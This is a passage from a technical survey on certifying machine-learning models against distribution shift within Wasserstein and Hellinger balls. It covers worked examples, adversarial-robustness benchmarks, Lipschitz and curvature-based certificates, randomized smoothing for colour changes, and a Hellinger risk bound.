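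An order-infinity specification is therefore a distributional claim about a pointwise property. With a limit of τ, it requires at least a share 1 − τ of nominal inputs to have no failure within r. A verifier built for pointwise claims can check this on sampled inputs. If it proves that the model passes throughout the neighbourhoods of 299 inputs drawn independently from P, the worst-case failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Inputs that the verifier cannot settle count as failures, which may loosen the bound but keeps it valid.

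### Lower orders give stronger claims

At equal radius, a lower order admits more distributions, so a claim about all of them is stronger. The earlier example shows how much this can matter. In it, 1% of the mass already fails, 4% lies 0.1 from failure, 15% lies 0.5 away and 80% lies 2 away.

| Radius | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.2% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 8.8% | 5% |
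| 0.5 | 41% | 25% | 20% |

At finite orders, inputs that stay put leave budget for others to move farther than the radius.

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses this freedom to construct an attack that moves each image in the direction that raises the loss fastest. At order 2, the step size is proportional to the size of the gradient, and a projection keeps the whole set of altered images within the shared budget. At order infinity with the maximum norm on pixels, the method reduces to the standard fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent attacks.

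The tested networks come from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers trained to resist attacks. The table gives their average accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard combination of pointwise attacks, and DLR is a loss based on the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the wrong labels.

| Pixel distance and radius | Order infinity, AutoAttack | Order 2, DLR loss | Order 2, rectified DLR loss |
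|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm, 8/255 | 57.7% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| Euclidean norm, 1/2 | 75.8% | 78.7% | 61.7% |

The order-2 ball contains the order-infinity ball, so worst-case accuracy over the order-2 ball cannot be higher. The figures in the DLR column therefore reflect a weak attack. Ordinary DLR wastes budget because the loss can keep increasing as the attack changes images that the network already misclassifies. The rectified loss is flat on those images, so the attack doesn't change them further. An attack using the rectified loss, like any attack, still gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

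Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, found stronger attacks. They first search for nearby misclassified versions of each image, then choose how much of the image's weight to move to each. Earlier attacks moved the full weight to a single destination. At order 2, the new method gave the lowest accuracy on every network they tested.

Resistance to pointwise attacks thus carries over only partly to order-2 shifts. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) tried to close the gap by training five pointwise-robust networks against order-2 attacks for up to 20 more passes through the data. Accuracy under order-2 attacks improved, while accuracy under pointwise attacks stayed about the same. The gains were smaller for networks that had already trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

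Such training minimises cross-entropy, which can favour a model that fails more often. Le and colleagues prove that, at every order and every positive radius, a classifier with a worst-case failure rate close to 100% can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one that never fails in the ball. A classifier that is barely right everywhere has a cross-entropy just below log 2, or about 0.69. One that is barely wrong on almost every input and confidently right on the rest can have a slightly lower cross-entropy. A cross-entropy certificate still bounds the failure rate, because every failure has a loss of at least log 2, but comparing two such certificates does not show which model fails less.

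### When no failures are allowed

Suppose the permitted failure rate τ is zero. The specification then requires the following.

| Ambiguity set | Requirement when τ = 0 |
|---|---|
| P alone | P produces failures with probability zero |
| KL or chi-square ball, any radius | The same |
| Order-infinity Wasserstein ball, radius r | Almost no nominal input has a failure within r |
| Finite-order Wasserstein ball, any positive radius | Almost no nominal input has a failure at any finite cost |

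When τ = 0, a specification over a KL or chi-square ball requires only that the failure rate under P be zero. P belongs to the ball, so its failure rate must be zero, and every other distribution in the ball is a reweighting of P, so it gives failure probability zero too. Enlarging the ball therefore does not strengthen the requirement. The same argument covers subpopulations of share α. The requirement still allows failures on inputs that P never produces. Total variation and squared Hellinger balls that admit new inputs can put some mass on any failing input, so a specification over them with τ = 0 rules out failure everywhere.

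For a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius ρ, let m(C) be the probability that a nominal input lies at a distance below C from some failure, counting inputs that already fail. Moving a share s of these inputs into failure costs less than sC, so the budget allows s to be as large as ρ/C, provided enough such inputs exist. Hence

> worst-case failure rate ≥ the smaller of m(C) and ρ/C, for every C > 0.

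If the distance between any two inputs is finite and the model fails on even one input, m(C) is positive for a large enough C, so the worst-case failure rate is positive at every positive radius. If almost every nominal input is infinitely far from every failure, no plan within the budget can produce a failure. The same argument works for other finite orders, with (r/C)ᵖ in place of ρ/C.

When all distances are finite, a zero-tolerance claim is therefore a pointwise claim about the entire input space, for any positive radius and any distribution at the centre. No finite number of tests can show that a failure rate under P is exactly zero, but a verifier that covers the whole input space can prove the Wasserstein claim without any data.

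This claim is impossible to meet for ordinary classification. Under the label-preserving cost that Sinha and colleagues use, a photograph of a cat can turn into a photograph of a dog and keep the label "cat". If P contains both labels, every classifier must fail on some image-label pairs that the ball allows, because it cannot give one image two answers. Zero tolerance makes more sense for a property that does not depend on a label, such as a limit on a controller's output.

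At order infinity, the conflict arises only between nearby images. Pydi and Jog note that a classifier can have zero adversarial risk at radius r only if the two classes are at least 2r apart. Otherwise, an adversary could move an image from each class to the same point, where the classifier must mislabel one of them.

The specification approaches the zero-tolerance result gradually as the tolerance shrinks. If an order-1 specification holds with limit τ, the lower bound above implies m(C) ≤ τ for every C below ρ/τ. At radius 0.1 and τ = 1%, at most 1% of nominal inputs can be less than 10 units from a failure. The distance is 1 unit at order 2 and 0.1 at order infinity. At any finite order, this distance grows without limit as τ approaches zero.

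### From pointwise results to a ball

Results about neighbourhoods also imply a bound over an order-1 ball. Take a coupling whose average distance is at most ρ. By Markov's inequality, at most a share ρ/R of the mass moves a distance of R or more. Any other mass that ends in failure must have started less than R from it. So, for every R > 0,

> worst-case failure rate ≤ m(R) + ρ/R.

If no coupling attains the Wasserstein distance, the same argument works with couplings that come arbitrarily close.

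In the example with ρ = 0.02 and R = 0.5, 5% of the mass is strictly closer than 0.5 to failure and ρ/R is 4%, so the Markov bound is 9%. The exact worst case is 8.2%. At γ = 1/R = 2, the dual gives the 4% of the mass at distance 0.1 a weight of 0.8, because moving it uses part of the budget. The Markov bound counts that mass in full, which adds a fifth of 4%, or 0.8 percentage points.

A poor choice of R gives a loose bound, such as 21% at R = 0.1. With the best R, the bound is at most twice the exact worst case. As R grows, m(R) rises and ρ/R falls. If they meet at a value v, the upper bound there is 2v, and the lower bound from the previous subsection is v. In the example, m(R) and ρ/R both equal 5% at R = 0.4, so the exact worst case lies between 5% and 10%. If m jumps past ρ/R instead, comparing the bounds on either side of the jump gives the same factor of two.

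An evaluator can therefore get a useful certificate from the share of inputs that a verifier can clear at a few radii, without knowing the exact distance from every input to failure. For a finite Wasserstein order p and radius r, the second term becomes (r/R)ᵖ.

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) combines the Markov bound with an estimate of adversarial risk that uses only the training data. For models fitted by convex optimisation, the method counts the training points that have a failure within R or lie exactly on the boundary of what the model accepts. This count gives an upper bound on the adversarial risk with a chosen confidence, whatever P is. Adding ρ/R extends the bound to every distribution in the order-1 ball, including one an adversary picks after seeing the model. Trying h values of R multiplies the permitted chance of error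 by h, which has little effect because the bound depends on that chance only logarithmically.

One example of the method uses 500 points drawn uniformly from a disk of radius 1 and the smallest convex set that contains them. A new point fails if it lies outside this set. For a Wasserstein radius of 0.001, the best of 30 values of R gives a bound of 20.9% on the failure rate, with 99.9% confidence. Moving probability from just inside the set to just outside it gives an actual failure rate of 11.8%. With 2,000 points and a radius of 0.0001, the bound is 6.6% and the same kind of shift gives 3.7%.

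### An application to reachable sets

*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) applies this result to dynamical systems with unknown equations. Its method uses sampled trajectories to learn a set for each time step that should contain the system's state. The sets can be balls, ellipsoids or zonotopes (a type of symmetric polytope). A trajectory fails if its state is outside the corresponding set at any time step. The method also perturbs the sampled trajectories during fitting and penalises sets that exclude the perturbed versions.

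The guarantee is the sum of the same two terms, ρ/R and a bound on the probability that some trajectory within R of the sampled one fails. Each trajectory counts as one input, so the guarantee covers the whole time horizon at once, and the states at different steps can depend on one another.

Pantazis and Chong ran five simulation experiments, each with 1,000 trajectories of a two-dimensional system. They tested the sets on 3,000 trajectories with slightly different average starting points and disturbances, and spread parameters about 5% larger. They calculated that this shift has a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.0243. The observed failure rate stayed below the bound for all three shapes. This agrees with the theorem but gives little information about how tight the bound is, because the test used one mild shift rather than the worst one in the ball.

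The second term can also be large. At a radius of 0.0243, it adds less than 10 percentage points only if R exceeds 0.243, and a larger R enlarges the sets or raises the first term. Pantazis and Chong acknowledge that the bound can deteriorate for much larger shifts unless R changes too. The distributional guarantee is currently a by-product of robustness to perturbed trajectories, so they propose building the Wasserstein ball into the fitting procedure next.

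### One input and the frequency of inputs

A patient wants to know whether a diagnostic model is right about their own scan. A specification that limits the model's error rate to 5% on every distribution in a ball does not guarantee that it is, even if the hospital's patients follow one of those distributions, because the scan may be one that the model gets wrong.

There is a narrow exception at order 1, where a model that meets the specification cannot fail on an input if more than a share τ of the nominal mass lies closer to it than ρ/τ. If the model did fail there, moving enough of that mass onto the input would break the limit without leaving the ball. With ρ = 0.02 and τ = 5%, more than 5% of nominal inputs must lie within 0.4 of the input. That may happen with a few numerical features, but so many medical images will rarely lie that close to a single image.

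A pointwise certificate applies to a particular input and doesn't measure how often such inputs occur. If we swap the masses of two groups in the four-group example, so that 80% of the mass lies 0.1 from failure and 4% lies 2 away, every input keeps its distance to failure and every pointwise certificate remains true. But the worst-case failure rate over the order-1 ball of radius 0.02 rises from 8.2% to 21%. Certificates for 10,000 images are therefore weak evidence about the failure rate if someone chose the images because they were clear. If the images are a random sample from P, the share that the verifier certifies estimates the probability used in the bounds above.

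Pointwise certificates also guarantee less for a new input than for a labelled test image. A verifier can show that the model labels a test image correctly throughout a neighbourhood, but for a new scan with no confirmed diagnosis, it can show only that the model's answer stays the same throughout. If the scan is a slightly distorted version of a nominal one and the neighbourhood includes the original, the distortion has not changed the answer. The model may still have been wrong about the original, and how often that happens depends on its failure rate under P.

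## Certifying a neural network from its smoothness

The bounds above take each input's distance to failure as known, but for a neural network that distance is hard to find. The Wasserstein dual contains the same difficulty, since at price γ it needs an upper bound, for every sample zᵢ, on

> sup over z of {ℓ(z) − γc(z, zᵢ)}.

If the slope or curvature of the loss is limited, we can bound this supremum without visiting every input.

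### Why no fast method works for every network

Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the largest loss in a box around an input is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Their proof relies on a 2017 construction by Katz and colleagues that starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The weights and the box are chosen so that knowing whether the network's loss can reach a given threshold answers the 3-SAT question. A fast exact method for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

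The proof covers a box, which is the Wasserstein constraint of order infinity with the maximum norm. At finite orders, the dual penalizes distance instead of imposing a hard limit on it. But multiplying the loss by a large constant makes the penalty negligible, so we should expect the same hardness at finite orders.

This still allows bounds that are somewhat too high, and exact answers in special cases. Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, train ReLU networks with one hidden layer by solving a convex program whose order-1 robust version has an exact, tractable form. They use the method to predict the hourly energy consumption of buildings. The method does not extend to deeper networks.

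A small example helps compare the methods for deeper networks. Suppose the only sample is at z = 1, the loss is z², inputs lie between 0 and 2, and the Wasserstein distance has order 2. By the earlier formula for this loss, the worst-case expected loss is (1 + r)² at any radius r up to 1, and it occurs when the whole sample moves to 1 + r.

### The largest slope times the radius

For a loss that changes by at most L per unit of distance, the earlier order-1 bound is the nominal loss plus L times the radius. It holds at every order because the order-1 ball is the largest. In the example, the slope of z² reaches 4 at z = 2, so the bound at radius 0.1 is 1.40, while the worst case is 1.21. The bound is higher because it uses the slope of 4, although the sample moves only to 1.1, where the slope is 2.2.

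A trained network made of standard linear layers and activations has a finite L, but the smallest valid L is hard to compute. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe the usual estimate in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a limited slope. A linear layer stretches Euclidean distances by at most its largest singular value, and a ReLU never stretches them, so the product of these factors over all layers is a valid L. Brau and colleagues call this estimate overly pessimistic.

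Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every distance unchanged, but each layer has a factor of 2, so the product is 4. This overestimate multiplies with depth. Ten layers with a factor of 2 each give a product of 1,024, so a radius of 0.01 adds more than 10 to the bound on the average loss. A classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so this certificate would not be useful.

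### The slope at the data

Bai and colleagues use the slopes at the samples instead of the steepest slope anywhere. For order p above 1 and a small radius r, their estimate is

> worst-case risk ≈ nominal loss + r · (the average of gᵠ)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where g is the size of the loss gradient at a sample, measured in the norm dual to the input distance. At order infinity q is 1, so r multiplies the average gradient size. At order 2 it multiplies the root mean square, which is larger when the gradients differ, because a shift can spend more of its budget on the steepest samples. If half the samples have gradient size 2 and the rest 0, the multiplier is 1 at order infinity and 1.41 at order 2.

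In the example, the gradient at the sample is 2, so the estimate at radius 0.1 is 1.20, just below the worst case of 1.21. At radius 0.5, the estimate is 2.00 and the worst case is 2.25. The estimate is not a certificate because it is linear and misses any upward curvature of the loss.

Bai and colleagues also convert the loss estimate into an accuracy estimate. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate, with an average loss of 0.2 on the images it gets right and 2.2 on those it gets wrong, or 0.4 overall. If the worst-case loss is 0.6 and the two group averages barely change, it must misclassify about 20% of images, so accuracy falls to about 80%. This assumes that small shifts hardly alter the distribution within each group.

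The calculation took Bai and colleagues 0.2 to 1.5 seconds for a batch of 100 images, depending on the architecture, whereas AutoAttack took 3 to 40 minutes. But at a pixel change of 8/255, the lower bound on accuracy exceeded the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks. AutoAttack finds inputs that the network actually misclassifies, so those lower bounds were false. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their results are asymptotic and warn against using them for larger attacks. The theorem does not specify how small an attack must be.

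### A price above the curvature

Sinha and colleagues obtain an actual upper bound by fixing the penalty γ instead of the radius. They set γ high enough to make the inner maximisation easy and accept the radius that results.

Suppose the gradient of the loss ℓ changes by at most K per unit of distance. If the transport cost c is the squared Euclidean distance, subtracting γc lowers the curvature by 2γ in every direction. When 2γ exceeds K, the function ℓ(z) − γc(z, zᵢ) is strongly concave, so gradient ascent from the sample zᵢ quickly reaches its single peak. Sinha and colleagues require γ > K, which also covers costs with half the curvature of the squared distance.

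The certificate takes four steps.

1. For each sample, climb to the peak. The peak's location is the moved point.
2. Average the squared distances moved. This is the achieved budget, and its square root is the achieved radius at order 2.
3. Average the heights of the peaks. Each height is the loss at the moved point minus γ times the squared distance, which Sinha and colleagues call the surrogate loss.
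4. For any budget ρ, the certificate is γρ plus the average surrogate loss.

At the achieved budget, the two terms in γ cancel and the certificate equals the average loss at the moved points. These points form a distribution inside the ball around the sample, so no smaller number is a valid bound.

With γ = 11, the peak in the example is at z = 1.1. The squared distance is 0.01, so the surrogate loss is 1.21 − 11 × 0.01 = 1.10, and the certificate at radius r is 11r² + 1.10.

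| Radius | Worst case | Gradient estimate | Largest slope × radius | Certificate, γ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.103 | 1.100 | 1.200 | 1.128 |
| 0.1 | 1.210 | 1.200 | 1.400 | 1.210 |
| 0.2 | 1.440 | 1.400 | 1.800 | 1.540 |
| 0.5 | 2.250 | 2.000 | 3.000 | 3.850 |

The certificate is exact at the achieved radius of 0.1 and gets looser on either side. At 0.5 it is worse than the slope bound, though lowering γ to 3 would make it exact there. If a network's loss curves sharply, γ has to stay high, so the certificate is exact only at a small radius.

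ReLU networks do not qualify, however large γ is, because their slope jumps at the kinks. Take the loss max(0, z), a sample at −0.01 and γ = 10. The penalised loss has one peak at the sample, with height 0, and a higher one at z = 0.04, with height 0.015. Gradient ascent stays at the sample because the gradient there is zero, so it returns a maximum that is too low. A larger γ does not prevent this, but limits it to samples closer to the kink. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the flat part of the ReLU with the curve eˣ − 1.

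Training uses the same moved points. When the peak is unique, the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to the network's parameters is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the moved point. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training. For smooth losses and a large enough γ, training provably approaches a stationary point at the usual rate for non-convex problems.

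### Experiments with circles, digits and a pole

Sinha and colleagues trained networks on synthetic points in the plane, labelled by whether they lie more than √2 from the origin, with a gap between the classes. The networks have two hidden layers, of four and two units, and γ is 2. About 70% of the points belong to the inner class, so a shift does most damage by pushing inner points outwards. Robust training moved the decision boundary farther outwards than ordinary training or training on fast gradient attacks did. The boundary was symmetric around the origin with ELU units but lopsided with ReLU units, for which there is no guarantee.

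The paper's MNIST experiment used a network with three convolutional layers and ELU units. At the chosen γ, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. All the training methods compared reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images, so training for robustness sacrificed little accuracy on them. Under projected gradient attacks, the network trained with the paper's method made fewer errors than the others.

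In both experiments, Sinha and colleagues plotted the certificate alongside the worst-case loss on test data. The certificate was above that loss and, near the achieved radius, almost equal to it. The plots omit the theorem's sampling error term, which they concede may be too large for security-critical uses. They estimated the worst-case test loss by gradient ascent, so the estimate could be too low wherever the ascent misses the maximum.

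The MNIST figures are not a proof for the training sample either. On the 2% of images without concavity, ascent may stop at a peak that is not the highest, making the certificate too low. For the rest, whether the certificate holds depends largely on how one checks concavity. Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate check that computes the curvature at each training point, but the curvature could be greater a short distance away. A proof needs an upper bound on the curvature over the whole region. A bound computed from each layer's weights would probably be loose, for the same reason that the product of slopes is.

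When they halved γ to train against larger changes, the inner problem was no longer concave for over 10% of the data, so they call the method a heuristic in that setting. The method also did worse against large attacks than methods trained for the maximum norm.

They also trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, altering the state adversarially during training. Episodes last at most 400 steps. When the pole had twice the mass, the robust agent's episodes lasted 334 steps on average, compared with 150 for an ordinary agent. With gravity five times as strong, the averages were 399 and 190. This supports the training method, but the agent used a table of values instead of a network, and the experiment included no certificate.

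### Concave certificates

Chu's approach starts from the growth rate of the loss at a sample, which is the largest increase in loss that a move of at most t can cause. The maximal rate Δ(t) is the largest of these increases over all samples. The approach does not require a finite slope or a derivative.

At order 1, moving mass by a distance t raises its loss by at most Δ(t). The worst-case risk can still rise by more than Δ(ρ), because some of the mass can move farther than ρ. Chu therefore replaces Δ with its least concave majorant C, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below it. For a concave function, the average of C over all moves is at most C of the average move (Jensen's inequality). Hence

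> worst-case risk ≤ nominal loss + C(ρ).

In the example with loss z², a move of t from the sample raises the loss by 2t + t² for t up to 1, and by 3 beyond that. The curve bends upwards until t = 1, so C is the straight line 3t over that range. At order 1 and radius 0.1, the certificate is 1.30, while the slope bound is 1.40. The certificate is exact, since moving a tenth of the mass from 1 to 2 raises the average loss by 0.3. For order p, the same construction applies to Δ as a function of tᵖ, and at order 2 it gives the exact value, 1.21.

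The method also covers losses with an infinite slope. For example, the square root of the prediction error has infinite slope at zero error, so its slope bound is infinite. But if the model's output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a move of t raises the loss by at most √t, which is already concave. At radius 0.01, the certificate adds √0.01 = 0.1.

Chu's lower bound comes from a shift that moves a share ρ/t of each sample's mass a distance t, to where the loss is highest. The distance t is chosen separately for each sample and is at least ρ. The average transport distance is then within the allowed ρ. If the lower bound is above the limit τ, the model violates the specification.

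The two bounds can be far apart when samples differ in their distance from failure. In the earlier example with four groups, 4% of the mass lies 0.1 from failure, and the exact worst-case failure rate at radius 0.02 is 8.2%. The maximal rate jumps to 1 at a distance of 0.1, so C(0.02) is 0.2 and the upper bound is 21%, while the lower bound is 3.2%. The upper bound is high because it is computed as if every sample were as close to failure as the most fragile one. It is also 21% in the earlier variant with 80% of the mass at that distance, where it is exact.

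### Growth rates layer by layer

Computing a growth rate exactly requires finding the largest loss within a distance t, which is the same NP-hard problem as before. Chu instead uses the adversarial score, a concave, non-decreasing function that bounds the growth from every possible input. Composing the layers' scores in order gives the score of the network.

The gain over the slope bound comes from layers that saturate. The tanh activation has a slope of at most 1, but its values stay between −1 and 1. In the maximum norm, its score for an input change of size t is 2·tanh(t/2), which is 0.92 at t = 1 and 1.93 at t = 4. If an earlier layer can stretch distances by a factor of 40, an input change of 0.1 becomes at most 4 before the tanh. The score then bounds the change after the tanh by 1.93, while the slope bound gives 4. Layer normalisation and softmax have similar scores.

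For linear layers, ReLU units and the cross-entropy loss, the score is the slope times the distance. The score for a standard ReLU classifier is therefore exactly the product of its layer factors times the distance, with no improvement. The score must also hold for every starting input, so it does not improve when the samples lie in flat regions.

Chu compared the bounds on a neural network with two layers of 16 tanh units that predicts the travel time to the centre of Madrid from two map coordinates. The data were 1,000 random points in the road network. For radii up to 0.001, the adversarial score was always lower than the slope bound. The gradient estimate fluctuated more during training and, as Chu notes, can be too low or too high. A second experiment, with larger convolutional networks on MNIST, measured the gap between training and test accuracy but computed no certificates, so how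 tight the score is for an image classifier has yet to be shown.

### Large networks with a slope of 1

The slope bound is the one researchers have applied to large networks, by changing the network instead of the bound. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds image classifiers whose weight matrices are all orthogonal, meaning that they rotate or reflect their input and preserve every distance. Each training step moves along the set of orthogonal matrices, with periodic corrections for rounding and approximation errors. The network combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting features between them instead of using convolutions. Each layer's factor is at most 1, so the product of the factors is too. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, while LipNeXt reaches 1 to 2 billion on ImageNet.

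| Method | Proven upper bound? | Networks in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Largest slope × radius | Yes | Up to 1–2 billion parameters, if built for a slope of 1 |
| Gradient estimate | No | Wide residual networks for CIFAR-10 |
| Price above the curvature | Only if the inner problem is concave for every sample | Three convolutional layers for MNIST |
| Adversarial score | Yes | Two layers of 16 tanh units |

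LipNeXt's published certificates cover individual images, but they are easy to convert into a bound on the failure rate over a Wasserstein ball. The margin of an image is the score of its correct label minus the highest other score. Brau and colleagues show that no change smaller than the margin divided by √2·L can alter the answer, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the scores in Euclidean distance. This quotient is a lower bound on the distance to failure, so it can be used in the dual formula for the worst-case failure rate. The calculation needs only one run of the network per labelled test image.

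Suppose L = 1 and the network misclassifies 1% of test images, with margins of 0.14 on another 4%, 0.71 on 15% and 2.83 on the remaining 80%. The certified distances are then 0.1, 0.5 and 2, as in the four-group example, and the failure rate over the order-1 ball of radius 0.02 around the test set is at most 8.2%. If the best known value of L were 10, the same margins would give certified distances a tenth as long, and the bound would rise to 26%.

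A network with a small slope also needs large margins to give useful certificates, and ordinary training can leave the margins close to zero. Brau and colleagues describe training losses that penalise any margin below √2·L times the desired radius. Trained with such a loss, LipNeXt improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of its kind.

Transformers are harder to certify because an attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so its slope grows without limit as inputs get larger. Chu's rules give attention a finite score if the inputs are bounded, and other researchers have replaced the products in attention with operations whose slope is limited. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

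## Certificates that treat the model as a black box

The methods in the previous section find the slope or curvature of a network from its weights. An evaluator who can only send inputs to a model and record its outputs cannot do this. Testing alone will not certify such a model over a Wasserstein ball, because the model might fail on inputs very close to the tested ones.

Two approaches avoid this problem. Kumar and colleagues change the model by adding random noise to every input. Weber and colleagues use a Hellinger ball, for which the losses of the unchanged model under the nominal distribution P are enough to compute a bound.

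### Random noise on every input

For each input x, Kumar and colleagues draw a noisy version x′ from a distribution S(x), such as a Gaussian centred on x, and return the original model's output on x′. The probability that this randomised model's output is correct for x is the original model's average accuracy over S(x).

The noise distributions around two nearby inputs overlap, so the randomised model is right about equally often on both. Suppose the total variation between S(x₁) and S(x₂) is at most ψ(d(x₁, x₂)), where d is the distance between the inputs and ψ is concave and never decreases. Then for every distribution Q within order-1 Wasserstein distance ε of P,

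> accuracy under Q ≥ accuracy under P − ψ(ε).

The proof has four steps.

1. Take a coupling of P and Q with an average distance of at most ε. Changing a label has infinite cost, so both members of each pair have the same label.
2. For each pair, the two accuracies are averages of one function with values between 0 and 1, taken under S(x₁) and S(x₂). They differ by at most the total variation, and so by at most ψ(d(x₁, x₂)).
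3. Averaging over the coupling, the overall accuracies differ by at most the average of ψ(d).
4. Because ψ is concave, Jensen's inequality bounds the average of ψ(d) by ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and Euclidean distance, ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, ψ(ε) is 0.197, so a randomised model with 90% accuracy under P has at least 70.3% accuracy under every distribution in the ball.

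Chu also combines a coupling with Jensen's inequality, but uses the growth rate of the model's own loss, which is hard to compute and requires access to the model. Noise provides a ψ that works for every model. The Gaussian ψ has a slope of at most 0.4/σ, so the noise limits how steeply the accuracy can change without changing the network.

The bound is nearly exact in some cases. Suppose each input is a single number, the original model is right exactly when the noisy input is positive, and σ = 0.5. If 41% of the inputs are at 0.35 and the rest are far to the right, the accuracy is 90%. Moving the 41% left by 0.605 is an average move of 0.25 over all inputs, and it lowers the accuracy to 71.3%, one percentage point above the certificate.

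The guarantee applies only to the randomised model, and the noise usually makes that model less accurate under P. The noise must also be drawn afresh for each prediction, because an attacker who knew the draw in advance could choose the shift to exploit it.

### Measuring a colour change by its parameters

Pixel distance is a poor measure of colour changes. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, so halving its red values from about 0.6 to 0.3 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.3 × √1024 = 9.6. With pixel noise of σ = 0.5, ψ(9.6) is almost 1, so the certificate gives no useful guarantee, even though a person would still recognise the object.

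Kumar and colleagues instead define the distance between two images as the size of the smallest parameter change that turns one into the other. A colour shift has three parameters, one each for red, green and blue. It multiplies each colour's values by 2 raised to the power of its parameter, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. Halving the red values therefore moves an image a distance of at most 1. If no choice of parameters turns one image into the other, their distance is infinite.

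The noise is applied to the parameters as well. The proof requires that applying a change θ₁ and then θ₂ has the same effect as applying θ₁ + θ₂. Adding noise to a shifted image is then the same as shifting the noise, so the overlap depends only on the size of the shift.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, a convolutional network. The table lists two noise settings for colour balance and one for each of the other two kinds of change.

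| Change | Noise | Certified loss of accuracy at distance ε |
|---|---|---|
| Colour balance | Gaussian, σ = 10 | 2Φ(ε/20) − 1, or 4 points at ε = 1 |
| Brightness and saturation | Uniform, from 0 to 12 in each parameter | ε/12, or 8.3 points at ε = 1 |
| Hue | Uniform rotation around the whole colour circle | None |
| Colour balance | Keep one colour channel, chosen at random | None |

For hue, the best certified accuracy was 87.9%, regardless of the size of the shift. A uniformly random hue rotation gives the same distribution whether or not the hue was already rotated, so ψ is zero. Keeping one random channel also makes ψ zero for colour balance, and gives a certified accuracy of 87.1%. In both cases the model is robust because the noise removes the information that the shift would change. The Gaussian noise with σ = 10 nearly does the same, since it usually leaves one channel much brighter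 than the others.

For all three kinds of change, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network under random shifts. This is a strong result because the worst shift of the same size could only lower the ordinary network's accuracy further. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was also close to the measured accuracy of a network trained with noise. The published version, *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023), confirms the findings on photographs of house numbers.

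Computing a certificate took about 25 seconds for 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. Earlier noise-based methods, which run the model many times on one input, take roughly as long to certify a single image. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the samples must reuse images with fresh noise. The 99.9% confidence therefore accounts for randomness in the noise but not in the choice of test images, which could change the result by about one percentage point.

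The theorem also covers adversarial attacks, with the average pixel change as the radius. Kumar and colleagues simulated an attacker who saves effort by skipping the images that are hardest to attack. Under this attack, the ordinary network's accuracy fell far below the randomised network's certified accuracy.

The theorem also applies to "unlearnable" data sets, whose publishers alter the images slightly so that a model trained on them does badly on clean images. The theorem bounds the difference in accuracy in both directions, so a randomised model's accuracy on altered validation images gives a lower bound on its accuracy on clean ones. The defence worked in the experiments, but the noise reduced overall accuracy substantially.

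### A bound from the mean and variance of the loss

The method of Weber and colleagues requires only that the loss lie between 0 and a known maximum M. They represent each distribution by the square root of its density, which behaves like a vector of length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 − H², where H is the Hellinger distance between the distributions. A Hellinger ball of radius ρ around P therefore contains all distributions within an angle θ of P, where cos θ = 1 − ρ².

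Let g = M − ℓ be the amount by which the loss ℓ falls short of its maximum, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of g under P. Write p and q for the densities of P and Q. The Gram matrix of the three vectors √q, √p and g√p contains all their inner products. For a Q at angle θ, only one of these is unknown, the inner product x of √q and g√p. The determinant of a Gram matrix is never negative, and here it is a quadratic in x, so x must lie between the two roots:

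> m cos θ − s sin θ ≤ x ≤ m cos θ + s sin θ.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, x² is at most m times the average of g under Q. Combining this with the lower limit on x gives

> worst-case risk ≤ M − (m cos θ − s sin θ)²/m.

This rearranges the published bound. It requires m cos θ ≥ s sin θ, because squaring a negative lower limit would not give a valid lower bound, and this condition limits the radius.

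Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% and the Hellinger radius is 0.1. Then M = 1, m = 0.9, s = 0.3, cos θ = 0.99 and sin θ ≈ 0.141. The expression in brackets is 0.891 − 0.042 = 0.849, and its square divided by 0.9 is 0.800. The worst-case error rate is therefore at most 20.0%.

If we write the nominal error rate as sin²φ, the bound simplifies to sin²(φ + θ), which is the exact worst case from the earlier coin-flip formula for every radius up to the limit. At the limit, where ρ² = 1 − √(error rate), the worst case reaches 100%, so the restriction loses nothing for pass-or-fail properties. For an error rate of 10%, the limit is a radius of 0.83.

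The next table shows how quickly the bound rises. The middle column gives the largest share of entirely new inputs that a distribution in the ball can contain.

| Hellinger radius | New inputs allowed | Certified error rate, from 10% under P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 14.6% |
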